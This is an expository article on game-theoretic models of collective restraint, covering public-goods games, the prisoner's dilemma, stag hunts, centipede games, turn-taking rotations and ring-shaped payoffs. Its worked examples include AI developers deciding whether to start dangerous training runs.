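# Circle games and repeated public-goods games as models of collective restraint

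## Restraint as a public good, and what a circle game is

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. One family of its models deals with collective restraint, where all the parties would gain if everyone held back from something, but each can do better for itself by going ahead. States face this problem with nuclear tests, and fishing fleets face it with a shrinking stock. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) may face it with training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, when nobody is sure they can control the result. In these models, restraint means forgoing a private gain that would harm the group, and defection means taking it.

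Restraint produces a public good. Whiteside (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, explains that economists use this term for things that are nonrival (one person's use leaves no less for anyone else) and typically nonexcludable (nobody can keep others from enjoying them). The classic example is a lighthouse, whose light warns every ship that passes. The safety that comes from not doing something dangerous also has both properties. When a state gives up nuclear testing, it alone loses the improvements that testing would have brought to its weapons, while every state benefits, including any that test anyway.

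Scott Barrett's book (2007), which Whiteside reviewed, covers "mutual restraint" in a separate chapter from the public goods that states supply by doing something, such as eradicating a disease. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, lists examples of goods that depend on countries not doing something: the non-use of nuclear weapons, non-proliferation, and bans on nuclear testing and on biotechnology research. Restraint in AI development may belong on the list too, since in a model by RAND, a US policy research institute, incentives favour acceleration until the parties have a way to coordinate.

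### The linear public-goods game

The simplest mathematical version has $n$ players. Each starts with an endowment $e$ and chooses how much of it, $c_i$, to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a multiplier $r$, and every player then gets an equal share of it, whether or not that player gave anything. Player $i$ ends with

$$\pi_i = e - c_i + \frac{r}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j .$$

A player who gives one unit gives up 1 and gets back $r/n$, while the group gets $r$ in total. So if $1 < r < n$, every unit given makes the group richer and the giver poorer. Giving nothing is then a dominant choice, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. The only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice) is the one in which nobody gives.

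The game is a dilemma only when $r$ lies between 1 and $n$, because outside that range the same choice is best for both the player and the group. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) explains that cooperation brings society no benefit when $r$ is below 1, and that a player always gains by contributing when $r$ is above $n$. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) states the same condition in terms of the return per unit, $\lambda = r/n$, which must lie between $1/n$ and 1.

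In an invented one-round example, four players each have an endowment of 10, and the multiplier is 1.6, so each unit given returns 0.4 to every player. For simplicity, each player gives all or nothing.

| Other players who give | Payoff for giving | Payoff for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 |

If all four players give, the pool of 40 becomes 64 and each ends with 16. If none gives, each ends with 10. But in every row a player gets 6 more by keeping than by giving, so a shared wish for the 16 does not by itself lead the players to give.

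The table can be read as a model of restraint by starting from the bottom row, where everyone holds back. A player who then defects takes a private gain of 10 but destroys safety worth 4 to each of the four players, including itself. The defector ends up 6 ahead, while the other three lose 12 in total.

The temptation can be smaller. In CORE Econ's *Repeated interaction*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, four farmers can each pay 10 towards an irrigation project, and each payment raises the income of all four by 8. A selfish farmer still keeps the money, but gains only 2 by doing so, while the other three lose 24 between them. The temptation grows with group size if the multiplier stays fixed. In the invented round, keeping the multiplier at 1.6 and going from four players to sixteen cuts a giver's own return from 0.4 to 0.1 per unit and raises the temptation from 6 to 9.

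That last result depends on the formula being linear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) reports an objection by Brennan and Brooks that in realistic cases each further unit of a public good is worth less than the one before, so the temptation to defect grows with the number of people already contributing and does not depend on the number of players. For restraint, this would mean that the last party to join a pause is the most tempted to stay out, because the others have already removed most of the danger. For some dangers, the reverse seems more plausible. If a single defector can cause the whole disaster, restraint by three parties out of four achieves almost nothing, and the fourth party's restraint is worth more than that of the other three combined. The linear game fits neither case exactly, but it is a good starting point, mainly because its arithmetic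 is easy to follow.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

With only two players who each give all or nothing, the public-goods game becomes the prisoner's dilemma. It has four payoffs: $R$, the reward when both cooperate; $P$, the punishment when both defect; $T$, the temptation payoff for defecting alone; and $S$, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone. The ordering $T > R > P > S$ makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whether the other cooperates ($T > R$) or defects ($P > S$), but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection ($R > P$).

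A blog post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, has a small example from the nuclear arms race. Building weapons costs 1, and a state that builds them alone can take 2 from the other. Two states that both refrain get 0 each. Two that both build get −1 each, having paid for a standoff. A lone builder gets 1 and its victim −2. Each state therefore builds, and both end up at −1 when they could have had 0. (Whether AI developers face payoffs of this kind is a matter of dispute, as the post's title suggests.)

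The stag hunt, also known as the assurance game, looks similar but works quite differently. In the version that *The Schelling Choice is "Rabbit", not "Stag"* retells, each member of a hunting party chooses whether to hunt a stag or rabbits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two hunters and that catching the stag takes both of them. Each gets 4 if both hunt the stag, and a hunter who goes for it alone gets 0. A hunter who chases rabbits alone gets 3, and each gets 2 if both chase them. So $R = 4$, $T = 3$, $P = 2$ and $S = 0$. *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (2011) gives this ordering, $R > T > P > S$, and another in which $P$ is above $T$. $R$ is highest in both.

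Here nobody gains by deserting a partner who cooperates. Joint stag hunting and joint rabbit hunting are both Nash equilibria, and which one the hunters reach depends on what they expect of each other. If a hunter thinks the other will go for the stag with probability $p$, his expected payoff is $4p$ from hunting the stag and $3p + 2(1-p)$ from hunting rabbits, so he should choose the stag only if $p$ is above two thirds. Hunting the stag is riskier in a larger party. If a stag takes four hunters and each of the other three is 80 per cent likely to do his part, all three will do so only about half the time.

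How to bring about restraint depends on which game the parties are in. In a stag hunt, they need assurance, meaning good enough reason to believe that the others will hold back. Assurance alone doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is certain the other will hold back still does better by defecting. Restraint then requires either different payoffs or a game that goes on long enough for defecting now to reduce a player's later payoffs.

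### Order and time

In both of those games, the players choose once and at the same time. Such models leave out the order of events; as *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* points out, each player chooses a plan and cannot revise it as events unfold. A market example in Osborne and Rubinstein's *Models in Microeconomic Theory* shows why games with an order of moves need a stricter definition of equilibrium.

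A competitor decides whether to enter a market. If she enters, the incumbent firm decides whether to cooperate with her or fight her. She likes entry with cooperation best, then staying out, then entry with a fight. The incumbent would most like her to stay out, but once she is in, it prefers cooperating to fighting. Suppose the incumbent threatens to fight, and she believes it and stays out. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither gains by changing plans alone, but it depends on a threat that the incumbent would not want to carry out. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats. It is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing at any point the game could reach, including points that it never does reach. The only one in this example is entry followed by cooperation. In any arrangement where parties hold back for fear of what the others will do to a defector, the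 same test requires that the punishers find it worthwhile to carry out the punishment when the time comes.

A player's choice also depends on its discount factor, $\delta$, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to a payoff one period later. Suppose a player can take 10 now, or hold back and receive 6 in each of the next two periods. With $\delta = 0.9$, the later payoffs are worth $5.4 + 4.86 = 10.26$ now, so the player holds back. With $\delta = 0.8$, they are worth only $4.8 + 3.84 = 8.64$, so it takes the 10.

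A party's $\delta$ can be low because the party is impatient or because the game may end soon. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash commented on the result and pointed out that in a game with no fixed last round, a constant chance of ending works exactly like a rate of interest. If a party would give next year's payoff a weight of 0.95 if it were certain to arrive, and sees a 90 per cent chance of the game lasting until then, its $\delta$ is $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$.

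### The circle game

In a circle game, the parties take turns in a fixed order, and each chooses on its turn whether to hold back or defect. For example, three AI developers, A, B and C, could each start a dangerous training run. A decides in January, B in February, C in March, and A again in April. Starting the run would give a developer a lead over the others, while holding back would add to the safety that all three share. Friendlier forms of turn-taking are common in everyday life, and *Reasons for Cooperating in Repeated Interactions* mentions business associates who take turns writing references for each other's job applications.

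Rotation changes what the parties know. In February, B does not have to guess what A is doing, because A has already acted. This assumes that A cannot hide a run, which is a large assumption. In the stag hunt above, a hunter who moves second and has seen the first go after the stag no longer needs to be two-thirds confident that his partner will hunt it, because following brings him 4 and deserting brings him 3. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the same knowledge does not help, because a second mover who sees that the first has held back takes the temptation payoff.

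Taking turns also changes how quickly the others can respond to a defection. If all three developers decided simultaneously once a quarter, B and C could not respond to a defection by A until the next quarter, when A could already change course. In the rotation, B can respond in February and C in March, before A moves again, which should discourage defection. The drawback is that if B responds by starting its own run, C faces two runs instead of one, and A can do nothing to calm matters until April. Discounting applies over the same interval. If $\delta$ is 0.9 per turn, a payoff that arrives at A's next turn is weighted by $0.9^3$, or about 0.73.

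The name "circle game" has no settled meaning in game theory. The closest term is probably the "circular game" in *It's Common Knowledge* (2019), a paper on logic puzzles. Players in a circular game sit in a circle and take turns saying what they know, so each can use the earlier answers, whereas in a "simultaneous game" they all speak at once. When players have to work out the colour of their own hats, the last red-hatted player to speak can do so within the first round from the earlier answers. Players take turns in the same order as in a circle game, but they only announce what they know, and nobody is tempted to harm the others.

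A game can have rotating moves, circular payoffs, both or neither. Payoffs are circular when what each party gets depends on its neighbour. If A's caution protected only B, B's only C and C's only A, the payoffs would be circular even if all three decided on the same day. *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) uses ring-network games of this form to measure how many steps ahead people reason about one another. The first player's payoff depends on the second player's action, the second's on the third's, and so on back to the first, while everyone moves simultaneously. The similar-sounding "circulant games" in *Circulant Games* (Granic and Kern, 2016) are two-player games whose payoff tables have a cyclical pattern, with no rotation of moves. The three developers' game has rotating moves but not circular payoffs, because their safety is shared.

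*Cyclic Games* (Selten and Wooders, 2001) presents the most closely related framework with a worked-out theory. It models situations that recur indefinitely while the people in them change, such as an industry that firms enter and leave. A player enters the game in some role, makes a few moves, collects payoffs and exits, and later someone else in the same role faces the same choices. The game need not have a beginning or an end. Selten and Wooders prove that it always has a stationary equilibrium, in which behaviour depends only on the present situation and not on how the players got there. The players may have to randomise. In one two-player example, the only equilibrium has each player choosing between two actions with equal probability.

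Another of their examples is a literal rotation, in which two roles take turns deciding whether to put a firm into a market. Each firm lasts two periods. It earns $U$ in a period alone and $V$ in a period with a rival; staying out is worth $W$. When $U + V > W > 2V$, the market is too small for two permanent firms, and there are exactly three stationary equilibria. In two of them, one role always enters and the other, knowing this, stays out whenever the first is there. In the third, each enters an occupied market with probability $(U+V-W)/(U-V)$. With the invented values $U = 6$, $V = 2$ and $W = 5$, that probability is 0.75, and potential entrants average only 0.8 more than they would get by staying out, compared with 3.5 in the one-sided equilibria. A rotation can therefore produce stable restraint that isn't mutual, since in the one-sided equilibria one role does all the holding back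 while the other earns 12 over each firm's life.

Players in cyclic games have a finite future before they exit, and their strategies are stationary, meaning that they depend on the past only through what the present situation records. In the circle game, the three developers return turn after turn and remember what happened. This difference matters a great deal for restraint because it allows the developers to use a trigger strategy, in which they hold back until someone defects and punish from then on. A stationary strategy can express this plan only if the situation facing the next mover includes whether someone has defected.

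## Defecting in turn: how a rotation is solved

The three AI developers in the last section took turns deciding whether to start a dangerous training run. Their choices depend on the payoffs. In the simplest version, $n$ players take turns. If the mover holds back, every player gets $b$ and the turn passes to the next player. If the mover defects, it gets $T$, each of the others gets $S$, and the game ends. Players discount payoffs by a factor of $\delta$ per turn. The letters $T$ and $S$ come from the prisoner's dilemma, but here each is a lump sum covering everything a player can expect after the defection.

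Most of the examples below use the invented values $b = 1$, $T = 6$, $S = 0$ and $\delta = 0.9$. Every player gets 1 on each turn when nobody defects, no matter whose turn it is. A defector takes 6 at once and leaves the others with nothing.

Ending the game at the first defection is a big simplification. It suits a defection that settles the matter, such as a training run that gives one developer a decisive lead, but not a breach of a fishing quota, since a fleet can break the quota this year and respect it the next. Mathematicians study games that end at the first defection as Dynkin games or quitting games. Vieille and Solan prove in *Deterministic multi-player Dynkin games* that versions with a fixed order of movers always have a subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided one ignores arbitrarily small gains from deviating. Solan (2002) studies a version in which each mover is picked at random,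 in *Subgame-Perfection in Quitting Games with Perfect Information and Differential Equations*.

### A known last turn

Suppose everyone knows that the game stops after ten turns. We can solve it by backward induction, starting from the last turn and working towards the first. On turn ten, the mover gets 1 by holding back and 6 by defecting, so it defects. The mover on turn nine knows this. Holding back would bring it 1 now and 0 on the next turn, so it defects too. The same comparison applies on every earlier turn, so the first mover defects.

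If all ten movers had held back, each player would have collected $1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^9$, or about 6.5. The first mover gets only 6 by defecting, so even the defector would have preferred ten turns of restraint. Making the game longer doesn't prevent defection. Over a hundred turns, restraint would be worth almost exactly 10 to each player, but the first mover still defects.

The unravelling starts because the last mover gains by defecting. Suppose instead that the run would be bad for everyone, with the developer that starts it losing 1 and each of the others losing 10, so that $T = -1$ and $S = -10$. The last mover now prefers to hold back. The mover before it can count on this and holds back as well, and so on back to the first mover, so with these payoffs a known last turn guarantees restraint.

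The best-known game that unravels is the centipede game, from *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981). *The Centipede Game* (Rasmusen, 2009) describes it with two plates of gold coins, one fuller than the other. The player to move can take the fuller plate and leave the other, or push both across the table, and the referee then adds a coin to each. In equilibrium the first player takes the fuller plate immediately and gets 2 coins, and the other player gets none. If they had kept pushing for a hundred rounds, each would have had 100.

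*A Note on Stabilizing Cooperation in the Centipede Game* (Brams and Kilgour, 2021) uses a four-round version of the game. The middle column below shows its payoffs, with the first player's payoff listed first in each pair. The right-hand column is for a second game, discussed later.

| How the game ends | Centipede game | Reciprocity Game |
|---|---|---|
| First player defects in round 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
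| Second player defects in round 2 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| First player defects in round 3 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Second player defects in round 4 | 2, 4 | 4, 2 |
| Nobody defects | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

In round 4 the second player defects to get 4 rather than 3. Expecting this, the first player defects in round 3 to get 3 rather than 2. By the same reasoning, the second player defects in round 2 to get 2 rather than 1, and the first player defects in round 1 to get 1 rather than 0. The game therefore ends in round 1 with payoffs of 1 and 0, although both players would have been better off with 3 each. The first player also defects in round 1 in the game's three other Nash equilibria, which differ only in what the players would do in later rounds.

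The rotation closely resembles a centipede game, except that the players collect their benefits as they go along instead of letting a pot grow and dividing it at the end.

### Whether players would really reason this way

According to backward induction, the second player should never get a move. If he does get one in round 2, the first player has just done something that the reasoning rules out, and it isn't obvious why he should use the same reasoning to predict what she will do in round 3. Rosenthal raises this problem with a similar game, and doubts that anyone can say anything sensible about the second player's decision without knowing more about the situation.

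Aumann (1996), in *A Note on the Centipede Game*, shows that the first player still stops at the first move if it is common knowledge that the players choose rationally at the points they reach (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on). This result requires no assumptions about positions the players never reach. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether real players ever have such knowledge of each other.

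Rosenthal argued that a player should treat the others' later moves as uncertain, because the others may make mistakes, decide that analysing the whole game isn't worth the effort, or have a different idea of what is rational. In his approach, the player puts a probability on each possible later move and then works backwards.

His numerical example shows how large this effect can be. He assumes that a player picks the better of two moves with probability $0.5 + 0.4D$, capped at 1, where $D$ is the difference in payoff between them, and that everyone knows this. At the last move, stopping is better by 1, so the last player stops with probability 0.9. The player before him gets 8 by stopping and can expect 7.3 by continuing, because there is a 10 per cent chance that the last player will make a mistake in his favour. Stopping is better for him by only 0.7, so he continues with probability 0.22.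 One move earlier, stopping is better by about 0.34, and the probability of continuing is about 0.36. This probability keeps rising towards the start of the game and reaches 1 some way before the first move. Small doubts about the end are therefore enough to make the players cooperate at the beginning, as most people in experiments do.

This is encouraging for restraint, but it depends on players gaining little by defecting, because the more they gain, the less the others can count on someone failing to defect. In the rotation, the last mover gains 5 by defecting. If Rosenthal's formula applied on the same scale, that player would defect with certainty, the mover before could not hope for a mistake, and the game would unravel from the end as before.

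### Dividing the same total differently

Brams and Kilgour propose another way out, in which the players remain perfectly rational and know exactly when the game ends. Their proposal is to swap the two players' payoffs whenever one of them defects, which gives the right-hand column of the table. In the resulting game, which they call the Reciprocity Game, the order of moves and the total payoff at each possible ending are unchanged.

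Backward induction now leads to cooperation. In round 4 the second player gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so he cooperates. In round 3 the first player gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The second player in round 2 and the first player in round 1 each get 3 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Both therefore cooperate throughout and end up with 3. Cooperating throughout is also a weakly dominant strategy for each player, meaning that it never does worse than another strategy, whatever the other player does. That makes it safer than the equilibrium of most games of this kind, because a player doesn't need to be confident about the other's reasoning.

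The players can adopt the swap themselves. Before the first round, each votes independently on whether to switch to the Reciprocity Game, and one vote in favour is enough. Both should vote for it, since the centipede equilibrium gives them payoffs of only 1 and 0. The second player could do better in the original game if play somehow reached round 4, where he could take 4, but the first player can prevent this by voting to switch.

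The swap needs a growing surplus to work. Brams and Kilgour checked sixteen centipede games that other researchers had analysed. The swap produced cooperation in every game where the total payoff rises from round to round, and failed in every game where it stays constant or falls. In the four games where the total goes up and down, the swap helped partly at best.

In a two-player rotation, the same swap would give the defector 0 and the other player 6. The last mover would then hold back to get 1, and all earlier movers would hold back too. With a known last turn, a partial swap is enough, as long as the defector forfeits slightly more than 5 of its 6. The last mover then prefers to hold back, and so do earlier movers, who have more future benefits to lose.

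Brams and Kilgour apply the idea to arms control. If a treaty has an end date, each side may be tempted to start building weapons shortly before it, and the other side, expecting this, may want to start even earlier. They suggest turning the advantage of breaking the treaty into a reward for the side that keeps it, perhaps through a gesture of goodwill or a threat to penalize withdrawal. Their historical example is US-Soviet relations after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The two governments set up a hot line in 1963 and agreed on a non-proliferation treaty later in the decade. The détente of 1969 to 1979 brought further reciprocal agreements.

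The example fits the game only loosely, as Brams and Kilgour partly acknowledge when they say that real negotiations may not follow its strict protocol. A hot line makes an accidental war less likely, but it doesn't transfer the gains from cheating to the side that was cheated. It's also hard to see how a state that had gained a military lead by breaking a treaty could be made to hand that lead to its rival. An outside body with the power to force this could presumably have enforced the treaty in the first place. In a footnote, Brams and Kilgour mention the more practical device of requiring each side to reach certain milestones before the next phase of a treaty takes effect. This doesn't reverse the temptation, but it can limit how much a defector gains at any one step.

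### No known last turn

Uncertainty about when a game will end doesn't always stop the unravelling. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, distinguishes a game that must end by a fixed date from one that has the same chance of ending in every period. With a fixed date, the longest time that could remain shrinks to zero, and the game behaves like one with a known end. With a constant chance of ending, the game looks the same after a thousand turns as it did at the start, and there is no last turn from which to reason backwards. The rest of this section assumes a constant chance, which is already included in $\delta$.

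Suppose that a mover expects all the others to hold back on every turn. If it does the same, it gets $b$ now, $\delta b$ on the next turn, $\delta^2 b$ on the one after that, and so on. The sum is $b/(1-\delta)$. If it defects, it gets $T$ and nothing more. Restraint by all is therefore an equilibrium if

$$T \le \frac{b}{1-\delta}.$$

A player who doesn't gain by defecting today won't gain by planning to defect on a later turn either, because the same comparison will apply then. The equilibrium is subgame-perfect, since every turn that play can reach is like the first. The other players don't have to give anything up to punish a defector, because defection ends the game and the defector loses its share of the future benefits.

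Now suppose that the mover expects every other player to defect as soon as it gets the chance. Holding back brings $b$ now and $S$ one turn later, when the next player defects. Immediate defection by all is therefore an equilibrium if

$$T \ge b + \delta S.$$

In the example, restraint is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ to a mover who expects restraint, but only $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$ to a mover who expects defection. Defecting is worth 6 in both cases. Both conditions hold, so the same players with the same payoffs may hold back forever or defect on the first turn, depending on what they expect of each other. Neither condition contains $n$, so the size of the circle does not matter at this stage.

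Restraint stops being an equilibrium if $\delta$ falls below about 0.83, since the future benefits are then worth less than the prize. Immediate defection stops being an equilibrium if $S$ rises above about 5.6, because a player who has little to fear from someone else's defection has no reason to defect first. Greater patience therefore helps players sustain an expectation of restraint, and reducing the losers' losses helps separately by removing the expectation of immediate defection.

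In the example in which a run costs its developer 1 and each of the others 10, a known last turn guaranteed restraint. Without one, a mover who expects the next player to defect gets $1 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -8$ by holding back and $-1$ by defecting, so it defects, even though nobody in the game gains anything from a run. An open-ended game makes restraint possible where defecting is tempting, but it can also lead to disaster when players defect only because they expect others to.

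### A small doubt about the others

Players are rarely certain of each other. Suppose that each of the other players has a probability $\varepsilon$ of defecting when its turn comes, perhaps because of a mistake or a change of leadership. Let $V$ be the value of always holding back, for a player whose turn it is now. With $S = 0$, its payoffs are as follows:

- On its own turn, it holds back and gets $b$ for certain.
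- On the next turn it gets $b$ only if the next player holds back, which has probability $1-\varepsilon$. After discounting, this is worth $b\,\delta(1-\varepsilon)$.
- After $k$ turns, it gets $b$ only if $k$ other players in a row have held back, which is worth $b\,[\delta(1-\varepsilon)]^k$. This continues up to $k = n-1$, the last turn before its own comes round again.
- On turn $n$ it is back where it started, provided that all $n-1$ others have held back. This is worth $\delta^n(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}V$.

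Adding these up gives

$$V = b\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}[\delta(1-\varepsilon)]^k + \delta^n(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}V,$$

and solving for $V$ gives

$$V = \frac{b\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}[\delta(1-\varepsilon)]^k}{1-\delta^n(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}}.$$

The exponents in the last term differ because discounting applies to all $n$ turns before the player moves again, but only $n-1$ of those turns carry a risk. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula reduces to $b/(1-\delta)$, as it should.

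For two players and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the numerator is $1 + 0.81 = 1.81$ and the denominator is $1 - 0.81 \times 0.9 = 0.271$, so $V$ is about 6.7. For five players, the numerator is about 3.43 and the denominator about 0.613, so $V$ is about 5.6. Defecting is worth 6, so a pair can hold back despite the doubt, but in a group of five each player does better by defecting. The table gives the results for other group sizes, together with the largest $\varepsilon$ at which holding back is still worth at least 6.

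| Players | Value of holding back at ε = 0.1 | Largest ε that restraint can bear |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 6.02 | 10.1% |
| 4 | 5.7 | 9.0% |
| 5 | 5.6 | 8.5% |
| Very many | 5.3 | 7.4% |

Group size matters now because a player runs no risk on its own turn. Every second turn is safe in a pair, but only one in five is safe in a group of five. The chance that all four others in that group hold back before a player moves again is $0.9^4$, or about 66 per cent. With these payoffs, going from two players to three does more harm than going from three to five.

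The doubt can also be self-fulfilling. If each of the five players thinks that each of the others has a 10 per cent chance of defecting, they all prefer to defect, and the true probability is then 100 per cent. The percentages in the last column are tipping points, below which a player holds back and above which it defects. Once the players expect each other to defect, restraint is hard to restore, because a member of the group of five would need to be more than 91 per cent sure that each of the others would hold back before it preferred to do the same.

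In Rosenthal's example, everyone was supposed to stop, so any surprise could only be good, and uncertainty encouraged the players to continue. Here the effect is reversed, because everyone is supposed to hold back and any surprise can only be bad.

The unreliable player's position in the circle also matters. Suppose that four of the five players intend to hold back as long as it is in their interest, and that only the fifth, E, has a chance of defecting of its own accord. D has the strongest incentive to defect first, because it moves immediately before E and has no safe turns to benefit from before E might defect. With the same payoffs, D holds back as long as E's chance of defecting is below about 25 per cent per turn, and defects if the chance is higher. C then faces a certain defection on the next turn and defects as well, followed in the same way by B and A, just as they would if the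 game had a known last turn.

### When play continues after a defection

Many defections don't end the game. A developer can stop a training run, and a fleet that has overfished can go back to its quota. To model this, let each player's choice stay in force until that player's next turn, and on each turn let everyone receive a payoff that depends on all the choices in force. Other players can now retaliate against a defection, but the defector can also reverse it.

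Taking turns could make cooperation easier here, since each player can see what the others have done and respond. It solves the problem completely in a pure coordination game, where all players have the same payoffs and so agree on which outcome is best, but still have to reach it together. *An "Anti-Folk Theorem" for a Class of Asynchronously Repeated Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 1995) gives an example with two players and two actions. Each player gets 2 if both choose the first action, 1 if both choose the second, and 0 if they choose differently.

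If the players always move simultaneously, they can be stuck at a payoff of 1 forever. A player who switches alone gets 0 and can't signal the switch in advance. Repeating the game doesn't solve the problem because, according to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including bad ones. In this example, any average payoff between 2/3 and 2 is possible. Lagunoff and Matsui call the inferior result a "coordinated mistake".

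Alternating moves break the deadlock. Suppose both players are using the second action. If the mover switches to the first, it gets 0 for one turn. The other player sees this and follows, after which both get 2 on every turn. Switching is worth $2\delta/(1-\delta)$ and staying is worth $1/(1-\delta)$, so the mover switches if $\delta$ is above one half. At $\delta = 0.9$, switching is worth 18 and staying is worth 10.

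This calculation assumes that the players stay at the best outcome once they have reached it. Lagunoff and Matsui (1996), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, a paper that appeared in *Econometrica* in 1997, prove that they do. Let $u^*$ be the best payoff per turn, and let $v$ be the lowest average payoff that any equilibrium could give the players once they are at the best outcome. Whoever has the move can always stay there for one more turn. Doing so brings $u^*$ on this turn and an average of at least $v$ afterwards, so

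$$v \ge (1-\delta)u^* + \delta v,$$

which simplifies to $v \ge u^*$. Even the worst equilibrium therefore gives them the best payoff for ever. It follows that if the players are patient enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium comes as close as one likes to the best possible payoff. The proof works for any finite number of players and also when turns come at random times, as long as no two players can change their actions at the same moment. A rotation of any length satisfies this.

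The proof depends on the players having identical payoffs. On its own turn, a player can protect itself by staying at the best outcome, but on the next turn the outcome depends on what the other player wants. In a pure coordination game, the other player wants the same thing. Players can retaliate, but doing so is pointless because the punisher suffers as much as the player being punished.

In a prisoner's dilemma, this no longer holds. Suppose two players take turns, with these invented payoffs: each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Both start out defecting. If A switches to holding back, its payoff falls from 1 to 0. B now gets 4 by continuing to defect and only 3 by holding back too. If B also expects A to return to defecting whatever B does, B has no reason to hold back, so A has no reason to switch. Both players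 defecting forever is an equilibrium at any discount factor.

Restraint can be an equilibrium too. Suppose both players use a trigger strategy that punishes any defection with permanent defection. If A defects, it gets 4 for one turn, then B retaliates and both get 1 on every later turn. Defecting is therefore worth $4 + \delta/(1-\delta)$ to A, compared with $3/(1-\delta)$ for continued restraint, so A holds back if $\delta$ is at least one third. The retaliation is credible because B does better by defecting against a player who will go on defecting. At $\delta = 0.9$ both equilibria exist, as they did when a defection ended the game, so taking turns doesn't remove the bad equilibrium.

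The general reason is that all payoffs in a pure coordination game rise and fall together, while in a prisoner's dilemma one player's payoff can fall as the other's rises. Rasmusen explains that this independence lets players punish a deviator without punishing themselves. Lagunoff and Matsui point to a theorem by the economist Prajit Dutta, which implies that the folk theorem applies to alternating-move games with this kind of independence. The punishments that can support restraint can therefore also support much worse outcomes.

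The stag hunt falls between the two. Both hunters like hunting the stag together best, as in a pure coordination game, but their payoffs differ when only one of them goes after it. For games in which everyone agrees on the best outcome, Lagunoff and Matsui find that moderate patience can be better than very high patience. Very impatient players stay in whichever equilibrium they are in, good or bad, and the folk theorem applies again to very patient ones. In between, there is sometimes a range of discount factors at which the best outcome is the only equilibrium. This range is certain to exist if the second-highest payoff in the game is less than 40 per cent of the way from the lowest to the highest. In the last section's stag hunt, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, it is 75 per cent of the way, so the result doesn't guarantee such a range. A hunter whose $\delta$ is above one half would still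 go after the stag first if he were sure that his partner would follow and stay with him.

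## Circular payoffs: when each party depends on its neighbour

With circular payoffs, a player who holds back helps only the next player along, rather than the whole group as in the rotations of the last section. In an invented example, $n$ farms surround a lake whose current carries each farm's waste to the next farm's shore. Every season, each farm can pay $c$ to keep its waste out of the water, which saves the next farm $B$ in damage. Since $B$ is larger than $c$, every farm gains if all pay. But in a circle of three or more, a farm gets nothing back from the farm it protects. Farm 1 protects farm 2 but depends on farm $n$ for its own clean water.

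### The ring of help

Suppose each farm sees only the water at its own shore, and all the farms follow the same rule. A farm pays as long as its water arrives clean, and stops for good after any lapse, its neighbour's or its own. Now farm 1 stops paying. Farm 2 finds waste on its shore that season and stops in the next one, farm 3 stops a season later, and so on round the lake. Farm $n$ stops $n-1$ seasons after farm 1 did, and farm 1 gets no dirty water until then.

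By stopping, farm 1 saves $c$ in every season from now on, which is worth $c/(1-\delta)$. After $n-1$ seasons it starts to lose $B$ every season, which is worth $\delta^{n-1}B/(1-\delta)$ today. It therefore keeps paying only if

$$\delta^{n-1} \ge \frac{c}{B}.$$

If every farm learns of the lapse at once and stops in the next season, the loss reaches farm 1 after one season, and the condition becomes $\delta \ge c/B$. The table compares the two cases for $B = 3$ and $c = 1$.

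| Farms | Lowest δ if only the next farm sees a lapse | Lowest δ if every farm sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Unlike in the basic rotation, the size of the circle matters here even when the players are sure of each other, because punishment spreads by only one farm per season. Making lapses public removes the effect of size, at least if nobody misses a lapse or imagines one.

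Farm 2 has good reason to carry out the punishment. Farm 1 has permanently stopped keeping farm 2's water clean, so farm 2 would gain nothing by continuing to protect farm 3. But with five farms and $\delta = 0.9$, farm 2 loses about 21 in present value from farm 1's lapse, farm 5 loses about 15, and farm 1 itself loses less than 10. The farm at fault loses least because it is the first to save $c$ and the last to get dirty water.

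If each farm instead watches the farm it protects, farm $n$ can respond to farm 1's lapse by no longer protecting it, and the loss reaches farm 1 after one season in a ring of any size. But farm $n-1$ is watching farm $n$ in the same way. If all it can see is that farm $n$ has stopped paying, it will stop too, and farm $n$ will lose 3 a season in order to save 1. Farm $n$ therefore does better to overlook the original lapse. It will punish farm 1 only if farm $n-1$ can tell a justified stop from an unprovoked one, which requires farm $n-1$ to know what happened further round the lake.

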